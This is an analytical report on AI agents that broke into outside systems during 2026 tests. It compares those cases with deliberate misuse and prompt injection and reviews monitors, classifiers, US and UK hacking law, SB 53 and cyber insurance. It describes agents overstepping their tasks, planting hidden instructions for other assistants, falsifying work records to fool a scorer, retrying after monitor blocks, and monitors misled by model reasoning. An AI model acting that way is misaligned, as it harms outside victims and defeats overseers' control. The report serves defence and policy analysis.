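Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said that existing tools could already do everything it described and that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces that other defenders could search for in their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately. An offensive security specialist quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that outsiders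 could verify very little of the account. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor of Anthropic, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also found that many in the industry thought the AI's role was unclear. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use an American service that was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen.

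These doubts are mostly about how much the AI did. The figure of 80% to 90% comes from one company's reading of its own logs, and it can support little more than the claim that the AI did "most of the hands-on work". But none of these critics suggested that the attacks were accidental, and intent distinguishes this case from those of 2026.

The hacking was similar to the July attack on Hugging Face. In both cases, groups of agents did nearly all the technical work and used stolen credentials to go deeper. The spies, however, chose targets that fitted what Klein described as the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, and took whatever was useful for intelligence. OpenAI's agents picked Hugging Face because it might hold clues about their test, and largely ignored its customers' data.

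The spies also seem to have supervised their agents more closely than the testers did. They reviewed the work before each escalation. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its agents as they worked, and Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the runs had ended.

In both kinds of case, the model went ahead without establishing who had authorised the attack. The spies told Claude that it was doing authorised testing, and the misconfigured exercises of 2026 gave it a similar impression by mistake. A model that first established who had authorised an attack would be harder to misuse and less likely to overstep.

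### Who intends harm and who chooses the means

It helps to ask separately who wants the harm and who decides how to do the job:

| Case | Who intends harm | Who chooses the means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | The user, the agent or both | The 2025 espionage campaign |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | Mainly the outsider | An email that gets an agent to download malware |
| "Whatever it takes" | Nobody, but someone has told the agent to ignore obstacles | The agent | The wiki job in Irregular's simulated office |
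| Unsanctioned action | Nobody | The agent | The attack on Hugging Face |

Prompt injection works because the harness passes web pages, emails and files to the model as text, just as it passes the user's request. An outsider who can add an instruction to one of those sources can exploit this, because the model may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agent is then working for the outsider instead of the user, who has done nothing wrong. The gym agent, by contrast, was still working for Andrew Bird when it cancelled a stranger's place.

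An investigator might struggle to tell deliberate misuse from an agent's own unsanctioned action afterwards. The agencies warn that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate because they record the activity under the agent's own account. The logs would look the same if the agent had acted without an attacker. To find out whether an outsider was involved, a company would need a record of what the agent had read as well as what it did.

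### Borderline cases

A manager who tells an agent to do whatever it takes probably does not want a break-in, but has told it that the result matters more than the limits. How close this comes to misuse depends on what the manager could expect. In 2024 few people would have imagined that an agent might hack a server to fetch a document. Since the publicity of summer 2026, it is harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen this, particularly for a company that puts such phrases in its agents' standing instructions.

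A dishonest user could also use the agent as cover by setting a goal that almost requires a break-in and then pretending to be surprised. None of the documented incidents of 2026 clearly fits this pattern. Bird's waitlist request probably doesn't, even if it looks suspicious. He tried to undo the cancellation and reported the flaw, which someone using the agent as cover would be unlikely to do.

In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that might have been evidence. This is misuse, but the same request from a colleague who only wanted to tidy up would be an honest mistake, and no filter could distinguish the two from the wording alone. Restricting the agent to what the requester is permitted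 to do would prevent the deletion in both cases, provided neither person had the right to delete security logs.

Sometimes the outsider instructing an agent is another agent. On OpenAI's message board, one agent posted "GO" to another that was hesitating. The message worked rather like a prompt injection, although no person had written it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went further and planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. An assistant that obeyed them would have been the victim of a prompt injection with no malicious human behind it. OpenAI now plans to train its agents to resist messages from unverified channels, which should also help against human attackers.

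### Accidents that attackers can copy

OpenAI warns that attackers will refine what its agents did by accident and use it deliberately. It calls such attacks a credible near-term threat and expects them to be more sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. The company sells AI and recommends using more of it for defence, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the spies of 2025 were already running groups of Claude agents, and they mainly lacked the ability to leave them unsupervised.

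There is also an economic reason to take the warning seriously. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that a shortage of skilled people has long protected small targets, because a tailored attack on a minor company took more work than it was worth. Agents can attempt thousands of such attacks cheaply, so an attacker can profit even if nearly all of them fail. The kind of confusion seen among OpenAI's agents in July would therefore do little to deter a criminal.

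A criminal would still need a comparable model without its safeguards. The model that did most of the work in July was an internal prototype, and OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July. Nobody could do that to a model running on a criminal's own computers. Zhuo and colleagues note that people who control such a model can also remove its safety training at low cost. Probably the biggest practical difference between misuse and unsanctioned action is that a deliberate attacker will try to remove safeguards, whereas an honest operator whose agent has gone wrong wants them to work.

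### Filters on hacking

Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three near the start, within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they would stop an agent that starts on ordinary office work and then turns to hacking.

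Anthropic therefore also ran the classifiers on the models' actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise an attack from actions alone. But these models spent hours attacking, and it is less clear that the classifiers would catch an agent that guessed one password during a long task.

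The filters don't help in hacking tests, where testers switch them off. They are also designed to detect hacking, so they probably would not have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### Monitors of actions and of reasoning

A different safeguard comes closer to the problem. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most of the agent's proposed actions before the harness carries them out, and blocks those that look dangerous or contrary to what the user would expect. Anthropic compared this with an offline monitor, which reads the record afterwards:

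| Share of the model's actions | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode would have blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| The offline monitor flagged | about 1% | about 50% | No figure given |
| The offline monitor flagged with the model's reasoning removed | about 50% | No figure given | No figure given |

After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue. If each action had the same independent chance of being blocked, it would ask after an average of about 7 actions by Mythos 5, 11 by Opus 4.7 and more than 3,000 by the research model. Blocks probably come in clusters, so the real numbers would differ, but for the research model the question might well have come too late. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack looked too much like a normal exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

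The models also reacted differently to being blocked. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, and the research model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple workarounds but did not test enough to say how often a workaround would succeed.

The offline monitor failed with Mythos 5 because it treated the model's reasoning as accurate. With the research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the reasoning mentioned the harm, so a monitor that couldn't see the reasoning would have missed it. A company therefore probably needs one check that reads the reasoning and another that ignores it. Anthropic has added a further classifier aimed at incidents like these.

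Reading the agents' reasoning would have worked better at OpenAI, where agents often wrote openly that they were acting outside their task. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July it had such monitoring mainly for its employees' coding agents, not for research tests. OpenAI has also tried its auto-review system on records of the attack. In this system, another model checks actions that need special permission. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

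Both companies were testing their safeguards on attacks they already understood. Anthropic's newest monitors, which block attempts to escape a sandbox, reliably catch its past incidents, but the company built them after those incidents. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI let the test continue after it had one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

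### Telling the agent where to stop

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. Part of OpenAI's hundredfold drop in attacks came from replacing the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with one that encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harm.

This is a large effect for a small change, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far. When many agents are running, even a hundredfold reduction may not prevent an attack. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven agents might have achieved far less, but a single agent found the 14 login tokens that got the others started.

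Instructions like these do almost nothing against misuse, because the attacker writes the prompt or lies in it. The same is true of two other measures that Anthropic recommends or has tried: making sure a task can be solved, and giving the agent an accepted way to give up, which a spy would not want it to do. Banning an account or prosecuting its owner can stop a spy but makes little sense when the owner is a tester who did not know what the agent was doing.

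### Which victims noticed

Some of the people and organisations that agents affected in 2026 noticed quickly, and others heard about it from the company responsible:

| Affected | Noticed without being told? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Its own monitoring |
| OpenAI's research systems | Yes, but it missed the significance of earlier warnings | Security alerts and an outage |
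| PyPI, the software registry | Yes, in less than an hour | Its own security systems |
| The open-source maintainer | Yes | Human review, with a public warning from another user |
| Two companies that Claude broke into | No | Anthropic told them |
| Philadelphia police | No, for 81 days | Anthropic told them |

The incidents do not suggest that agents are especially hard to detect. Hugging Face and PyPI are constant targets for attackers and had systems looking for intruders, and open-source maintainers are used to checking strangers' code. The two companies that noticed nothing had apparently left themselves open to basic methods, and would probably have missed a human intruder too. However, AISI warns that in several of its cases no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

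When victims noticed nothing, the best record of the break-in was in the developer's files. Anthropic also detected the espionage campaign from the use of its own service, and then told the organisations affected. A developer that hosts its models can therefore watch for misuse and accidents in the same place. In 2026, however, the developers often checked their records late. Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up their own systems on 20 July, they had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

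If Hugging Face had known sooner that the attack was an accident, it could have asked OpenAI to switch the agents off. The same request would be useless with a deliberate attacker, such as a spy.

### Whether the basics are enough

Official advice on AI-driven attacks is mainly that organisations should do familiar things properly. In a joint statement, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, say success will come from "getting the basics right". They ask leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who has access and rehearse for a breach. They say these steps are not new but have become urgent. The UK's AISI gave similar advice after its own incident.

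The incidents largely support this. Agents got into several organisations using weak passwords or exposed credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's machines using a publicly known flaw that a timely update might have closed. Updates could not have fixed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, but stricter separation between its systems might have limited the damage. The position is simpler for an organisation that an agent attacks from outside, because it is hard to name a useful defence against an agent that would not also work against a human.

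The Five Eyes statement, however, covers malicious people with better tools, not an organisation whose own agent attacks somebody else. The agencies discuss that case in separate guidance on agents, where they are less confident. They acknowledge that rules designed for human actors do not always carry over to agents, and that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss an intruder who uses a trusted agent's identity.

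Zhuo and colleagues argue that many safeguards on AI models assume harmful intent will show up in a single prompt or response, when a series of harmless-looking steps can end in harm. They are mainly worried about attackers who hide their intent, as the spies did by splitting up their jobs. The problem is worse when there is no harmful intent to detect. The OpenAI agent that attacked a package store in May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet, and a filter would have found nothing wrong with that request.

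This is a strong objection to relying on checks of what the user wants, but a weaker one to checks on what the agent does. Checks on the agent's actions flagged much of the activity in most of the cases where Anthropic and OpenAI tried them, and they also work against spies, at least when the developer hosts the model. As a remedy, Zhuo and colleagues propose that defenders build hacking agents and confine them to audited cyber ranges, but AISI's agents were attacking a cyber range when they turned to real people.

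Basic defences also don't cover an agent that does harm through access anyone could have. The false tip in Philadelphia broke no security control, because the police wanted the public to fill in the form. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and give them only low-risk tasks. That would keep an agent away from a company's payments or firewall, but booking a gym class would presumably have counted as low-risk.

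## How registers, laws and insurers classify it

A company whose agent breaks into someone else's system may have to report the break-in to a regulator, defend itself in court and claim on its insurance. Each depends on whether the event fits a written definition, and most of these definitions predate July 2026.

### Lists of risks and incidents

*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the attack to the "AI system's malfunction during testing". The same monitor classified the Melbourne gym case as misuse, although in both cases an agent harmed outsiders while doing a job and nobody is known to have wanted that harm. The entries are written by software, and their inconsistency suggests that neither label fits easily.

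*When AI goes off-script*, an article for insurers by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, says the agent did not malfunction, in the sense of failing to work as designed. It says the agent broke in because that was "the most efficient route to fulfil its assigned objective". That is doubtful, because the METR and Redwood investigation found that the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Whether they malfunctioned depends on whether "as designed" means as OpenAI wanted or as it trained them. They did not do what OpenAI wanted, but it had trained them to be persistent.

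The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts for some 30 governments, also separates malicious use, which includes cyberattacks, from malfunctions, which include loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face had the effects of a cyberattack but resulted from a malfunction, so it belongs partly in both categories.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026), on the UK case, avoids this choice by recording who was involved. It names Anthropic and OpenAI as the alleged developers and AISI among the deployers. It lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed, although its description reports that nobody identified any real-world harm. This format is more useful for finding out whom to ask about an incident than for learning what went wrong.

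The best-fitting existing category comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list for agents seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its last entry is "Rogue Agents", which it associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Its example is a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database. The list has separate entries for agents hijacked by outsiders and agents that misuse their tools.

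So security specialists already had a category for agents that cause harm on their own, but it also covers agents controlled by attackers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as covering "compromised or misaligned agents" that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate". "Maliciously" also doesn't seem to fit an agent that cancelled a stranger's pilates place to please its user.

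The July attack would fit several other OWASP entries, including abuse of privileges and insecure communication between agents. A security team can use such a list without deciding which entry an incident belongs to, but a regulator or court usually has to decide how to classify the incident.

### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and report on "catastrophic risks". According to an analysis of the bill for a California Assembly committee, the conduct that counts includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, described the signed law in similar terms.

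The cyberattack clause depends on supervision and does not mention motive. It would cover a criminal who launched an agent and left it unsupervised, as well as a developer who lost control of a test. It might not cover the spies who used Claude in 2025, because they reviewed its work before each escalation.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the clause, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it while it was happening. OpenAI could reply that its staff were supervising the test, since they looked into an alarm on 27 June and let the run continue. That defence would be awkward because it would mean they had supervised the test badly.

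The damage threshold rules the case out much more clearly. The risk must be of an incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases caused no reported damage (Reuters, in Carrier Management, 2026). The victims must have spent something on cleaning up, but even a hypothetical $10 million bill would be 1% of the threshold.

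An incident far below the threshold can still matter under SB 53, because developers must assess what their models might do. According to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. This duty is probably the most relevant part of the law, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

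Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger. It lists loss of control and deliberate evasion of safeguards among the incidents covered, but under the Act, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. None of the 2026 incidents caused either.

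It is less clear whether the Act's clause on deception applies. The clause covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their work to fool the scorer they believed was checking them, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill, not deception. The developer is the first to judge whether that showed a materially higher risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

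Whether Google had to report its three intrusions to California depends on how a reportable incident is defined. The company knew about them in July and confirmed them publicly in September, after a newspaper asked. If every unauthorised break-in by a model were reportable, Google would have had to tell the state by mid-August at the latest, but under the existing wording it probably never had to report them.

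### Other rules for developers

New York legislators originally chose wording that fits these cases better. The version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 treated a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows.

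Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate systemic risks. Cyber offence mainly covers models that make large attacks easier for people to carry out, while loss of control concerns people's ability to direct a model, change it or shut it down. A developer following the code would have to consider the July attack under both headings. That seems right, because the agents' hacking skill made the attack serious and OpenAI's poor control over them allowed it to happen.

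None of these rules settles who should compensate a victim. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so victims would not have to prove that anyone meant harm. For now, victims in the United States have to rely on existing law.

### What American hacking law requires

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Above the Law, a legal news site, calls it "infamously broad". It is broad in what it covers, since nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, but it is much narrower about a defendant's state of mind. The U.S. Code contains four offences that could apply to a break-in by an agent:

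| Offence | What the person must have intended | What must have resulted |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Access without authorisation, or beyond it | The person got information from the computer |
| Sending harmful code or commands | The damage itself | Damage |
| Reckless damage | Access without authorisation | Damage that the person caused recklessly |
| Damage and loss | Access without authorisation | Damage and financial loss |

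Damage means any impairment of data or of a system, and loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion. A victim like Hugging Face could probably show both. Intent, in the middle column, is harder to establish, and every offence requires somebody to have intended either the unauthorised access or the damage.

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that the July conduct would plainly be criminal if a human had knowingly done it, but that the question is more complex for an agent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) consider a developer that turns off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet. They argue that the developer may be disregarding a known risk, which could make it criminally liable for reckless damage.

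That argument addresses the damage but not the access. The offence covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the person accessed the computer intentionally. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has noted that most statutes on unauthorised access require a person to know about both the access and the lack of permission. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have known at the time that they had.

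### The Morris worm in court

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on the prosecution of Robert Morris, the graduate student whose program spread across the early internet in 1988. Schneier on Security also makes the comparison with Morris and asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

*United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes a self-copying program that Morris wrote to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. He worried that programmers would stop it by faking a "yes", so he had it install a copy anyway one time in seven. The copies checked the same machines more often than he had expected and multiplied, and computers at universities, military sites and medical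 research centres crashed or froze. Dealing with the program cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A jury convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

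On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The statute at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss. The judges compared this with the 1984 version, which had required knowledge for both the access and the harm. When Congress rewrote the law in 1986, it put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges concluded that the government did not have to prove he intended the harm.

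Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and all three were on the network. The judges rejected this too, because he had designed the program to reach computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords.

The ruling helps a prosecutor in the OpenAI case on some points but not on the most difficult one:

| Question | Morris | OpenAI in July 2026 |
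|---|---|---|
| Was the access unauthorised? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a person intend it? | Yes, he built the program to enter other people's computers | Nobody is known to have intended it |
| Did anyone have to intend the harm? | No | No, for three of the four offences |

According to the ruling, Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. If OpenAI's fault was carelessness, the ruling supports the defence.

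The other case Cohen and colleagues cite has the same limit. In 2021 a court let a claim go ahead against Porsche, whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche had sent the update to the car deliberately, even though it had not meant to do any damage.

A prosecutor would probably have to argue that OpenAI knew its agents would break into outside systems if the tests continued. The company had warnings in June and early July, including signs that agents had taken over its package store. These gave staff reason to worry, but that is closer to recklessness than to intent. The argument would be stronger against a developer that ran the same test the same way today.

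Political pressure to prosecute has grown, however. Cohen and colleagues point to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. But an executive order cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. In August, Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that, according to law firms, no court had yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

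### Who accessed the computer?

A US appeals court did rule on a related point that month. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's site for users without identifying itself as AI. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges found Amazon unlikely to win under the hacking statute. In their view, the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help, because the statute applies to access by a person and a software tool is not one.

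The reasoning depended on how the agent worked. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The judges left open the possibility that a developer could be liable if its agent were more autonomous or connected to a website from the developer's own servers. The ruling was preliminary and concerned Amazon's chances of success.

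Under that reasoning, if Andrew Bird's agent ran on his own computer, Bird would be the person who accessed the Melbourne gym's booking system. The ruling does not bind Australian courts, but it shows how a rule that protects developers when an agent follows instructions could leave ordinary users responsible when the agent does more than they asked.

OpenAI would be in a weaker position than Perplexity because no outside user had set the task and the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. A court could therefore more easily find that OpenAI itself had accessed Hugging Face, but would still have to decide whether it had done so intentionally.

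### The gap in British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 produces much the same result. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) finds no sign of such intent in the July attack. The law firm identifies a possible gap in the law and asks whether it should be an offence to "negligently or recklessly" release a system that can do real damage.

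Section 3 of the Act covers recklessness, but in the same limited way as the American statute. A person can be guilty of recklessly impairing a computer only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. AISI's staff knew they had connected their agents to the internet, but there is no evidence that they knew an agent was sending malicious code to strangers until security staff noticed the traffic. They then stopped the tests within an hour.

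So a person who deliberately sends an agent to break into a company commits a crime in either country, but a person who carelessly lets an agent do the same may not. This difference may be justified, because criminal law often treats carelessness more leniently than intent, and an offence of careless release could also criminalise researchers who test agents responsibly but make a mistake. Victims may care more about compensation, which does not require a criminal conviction.

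### Who pays the victim

The US hacking statute also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, far below SB 53's damage threshold of $1 billion. A civil claim still requires a violation of the statute, so it raises the same question of intent. The statute does not allow claims for negligent software design, so a victim who wanted to argue that a developer had designed an agent carelessly would have to sue under ordinary negligence law.

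Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, connects the July attack with AB 316, a California law that took effect at the start of 2026. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else shares the blame.

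Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that describing an AI as "going rogue" may hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. Ciaran Martin, who is wary of new legislation after every incident, suggested that clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures in testing. He thought that deciding who should be responsible once businesses release agents into general use was a larger question.

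Even if people must always answer for what an AI agent does, someone has to decide which people. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, find that existing law gives only partial guidance. In law, an agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, and the rules assume that the two can agree on what that authority covers. Product liability rules were designed for goods that are more or less finished when the manufacturer sells them, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends partly on the model, the harness and what the user typed.

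Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reach a similar conclusion about agents built for security testing. With older hacking tools, one could usually identify the person responsible, because an operator chose the target and the tool had a known list of functions. With an agent, they argue, responsibility spreads across the user, the model's maker, the builder of the surrounding software and whoever deploys the agent. They consider the combination of unpredictable actions, open-ended effects and unskilled users "a qualitatively different regime", though they do not regard any of the three as new by itself.

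Courts already divide blame among several parties, such as the owner, builder and architect of a building that collapses. Agents add a problem of evidence, because the parties may disagree about why the agent acted as it did and only the developer may have the records. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, as a defence against a charge of recklessness. But a court could treat the same documents as evidence that the company recognised the risk and went ahead.

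### Whether insurance covers it

Cyber insurance pays for things like restoring systems, investigating a breach and making up for lost business. The insurer Munich Re estimates that customers spent nearly $15 billion on it worldwide in 2025. A policy pays only if the loss fits a defined event, called a trigger, and insurers generally write these definitions assuming an intruder.

A company that an agent attacks from outside should usually be covered, because the agent got into its systems without permission. But Reed Smith, a law firm, warns that most cyber policies refer to unauthorised access by a person. An insurer could in theory argue that an agent is not a person, although it would be hard to defend a policy that covered break-ins only when a human typed the commands.

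The loss is harder to classify when it falls on the company running the agent. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that gives an agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. The firm has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker, and the agent had permission to be on the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives a simpler case, in which an agent uses valid credentials to delete its owner's records. It also warns that limits for AI claims can be low, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000.

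Some policies explicitly distinguish insiders from outsiders. Under one definition in a British policy from Hiscox (2024), the word hacker "does not include any of your employees, sub-contractors or outsourcers". An AI agent is none of these, but it does similar work with similar access, so the insurer and the customer could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as an insider.

Other insurers have changed their wording to cover AI. Coalition (2024) added an "AI security event", in which AI technology causes a computer system's security to fail, to its definition of a security failure. It has since included this wording in its basic cyber policy. The change should help a firm whose agent breaks through the firm's own defences. It is less clear that it would help a firm whose agent makes a bad decision without breaching security, like the backup agent that deletes the wrong files.

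### Exclusions

Insurers have been more restrictive outside cyber policies. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professional firms and managers of pension and benefit plans. The exclusion, reproduced in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising from the actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity". It also lists breach of any duty concerning the "containment" of AI, which would apply directly to an agent that escaped its sandbox during a test.

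The words "by any person or entity" could also leave a victim without cover. Suppose an agent deployed by another firm broke into a company, and shareholders sued the company's directors. The claim would arguably arise from that firm's deployment of AI, even if the company had used none itself. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a different exclusion that some insurers use, which applies to generative AI used "by the insured". That wording would not affect the victim's cover.

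The table shows how these wordings apply to the two companies. Each row covers one clause by itself, and the rest of a contract could change the result.

| Wording | Company whose own agent did the damage | Company that an outside agent attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by a person | Doubtful if the agent had permission to be there | Probably covered |
| Coalition's AI security event | Covered if the company's own security failed | Probably covered |
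| Exclusion for the insured's use of generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Berkley's exclusion | Excluded | Possibly excluded |

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has also issued optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that they apply to general liability policies, which cover matters such as injury and property damage. Cyber insurers have done less to exclude AI, and Fenwick, a law firm, calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks for now.

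### How insurers see the risk

Cyber insurers and brokers have mostly declined to treat agents as a new kind of risk. Serene Davis, head of cyber at the insurer QBE, told Reuters that her company treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". QBE's cyber policy still applies if an agent causes a conventional incident such as a data breach. Ed Ventham, a London broker, took a similar view in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* (Garlick, 2026) the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. He advised companies to govern their agents "like a privileged employee", with logged permissions and human approval.

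These companies sell cyber policies, so they have a reason to reassure customers that the policies still work. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla sells separate AI cover, has the opposite interest. He told Reuters that some losses would "absolutely" fall within cyber policies, and that the hard cases were those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Both sides therefore agree that a data breach counts as one no matter who or what causes it, but they disagree about how much loss falls outside cyber policies.

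Perhaps the fairest summary is Morgan Lewis's view that agents may not create a wholly new category of loss but "can make conventional categories harder to apply". Insurers already pay for some accidents, and Munich Re has noted that claims from non-malicious causes, such as human error or faulty software, are becoming more important. If an agent makes an expensive decision but does nothing unauthorised, the loss might fit better under professional liability insurance, provided that policy does not exclude AI.

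*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to map the whole market shortly before the July incidents. It compared 55 AI threats, including rogue agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, giving 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a visible position on only 461 of these. They claimed to cover 53% of the 461, excluded 20% and were unclear about the other 27%. The study relied largely on public descriptions, including marketing, so insurers could end up paying in far fewer cases than they claim to cover.

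Leung and colleagues consider only one problem new for insurers, which is that many companies depend on the same few AI models, so a single fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They do not consider the absence of an attacker new. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because the premiums of customers who have no losses in a given year pay for those who do. If a model tends to get round obstacles, every company using it has an agent with the same tendency, whereas human error is rarely shared so widely. Executives told Reuters that parts of the industry were discussing exclusions for such events.

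How insurers assess individual customers may change sooner. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, told Garlick that insurers would probably accept AI under human oversight more readily than fully autonomous agents. The test in SB 53 similarly depends on supervision rather than motive. James expected difficulties with an autonomous agent unless its owner had given it very detailed instructions about "not only what to do, but what not to do". By that standard, the Melbourne gym agent would have been a poor risk because, as far as anyone has reported, Bird told it only what he wanted.
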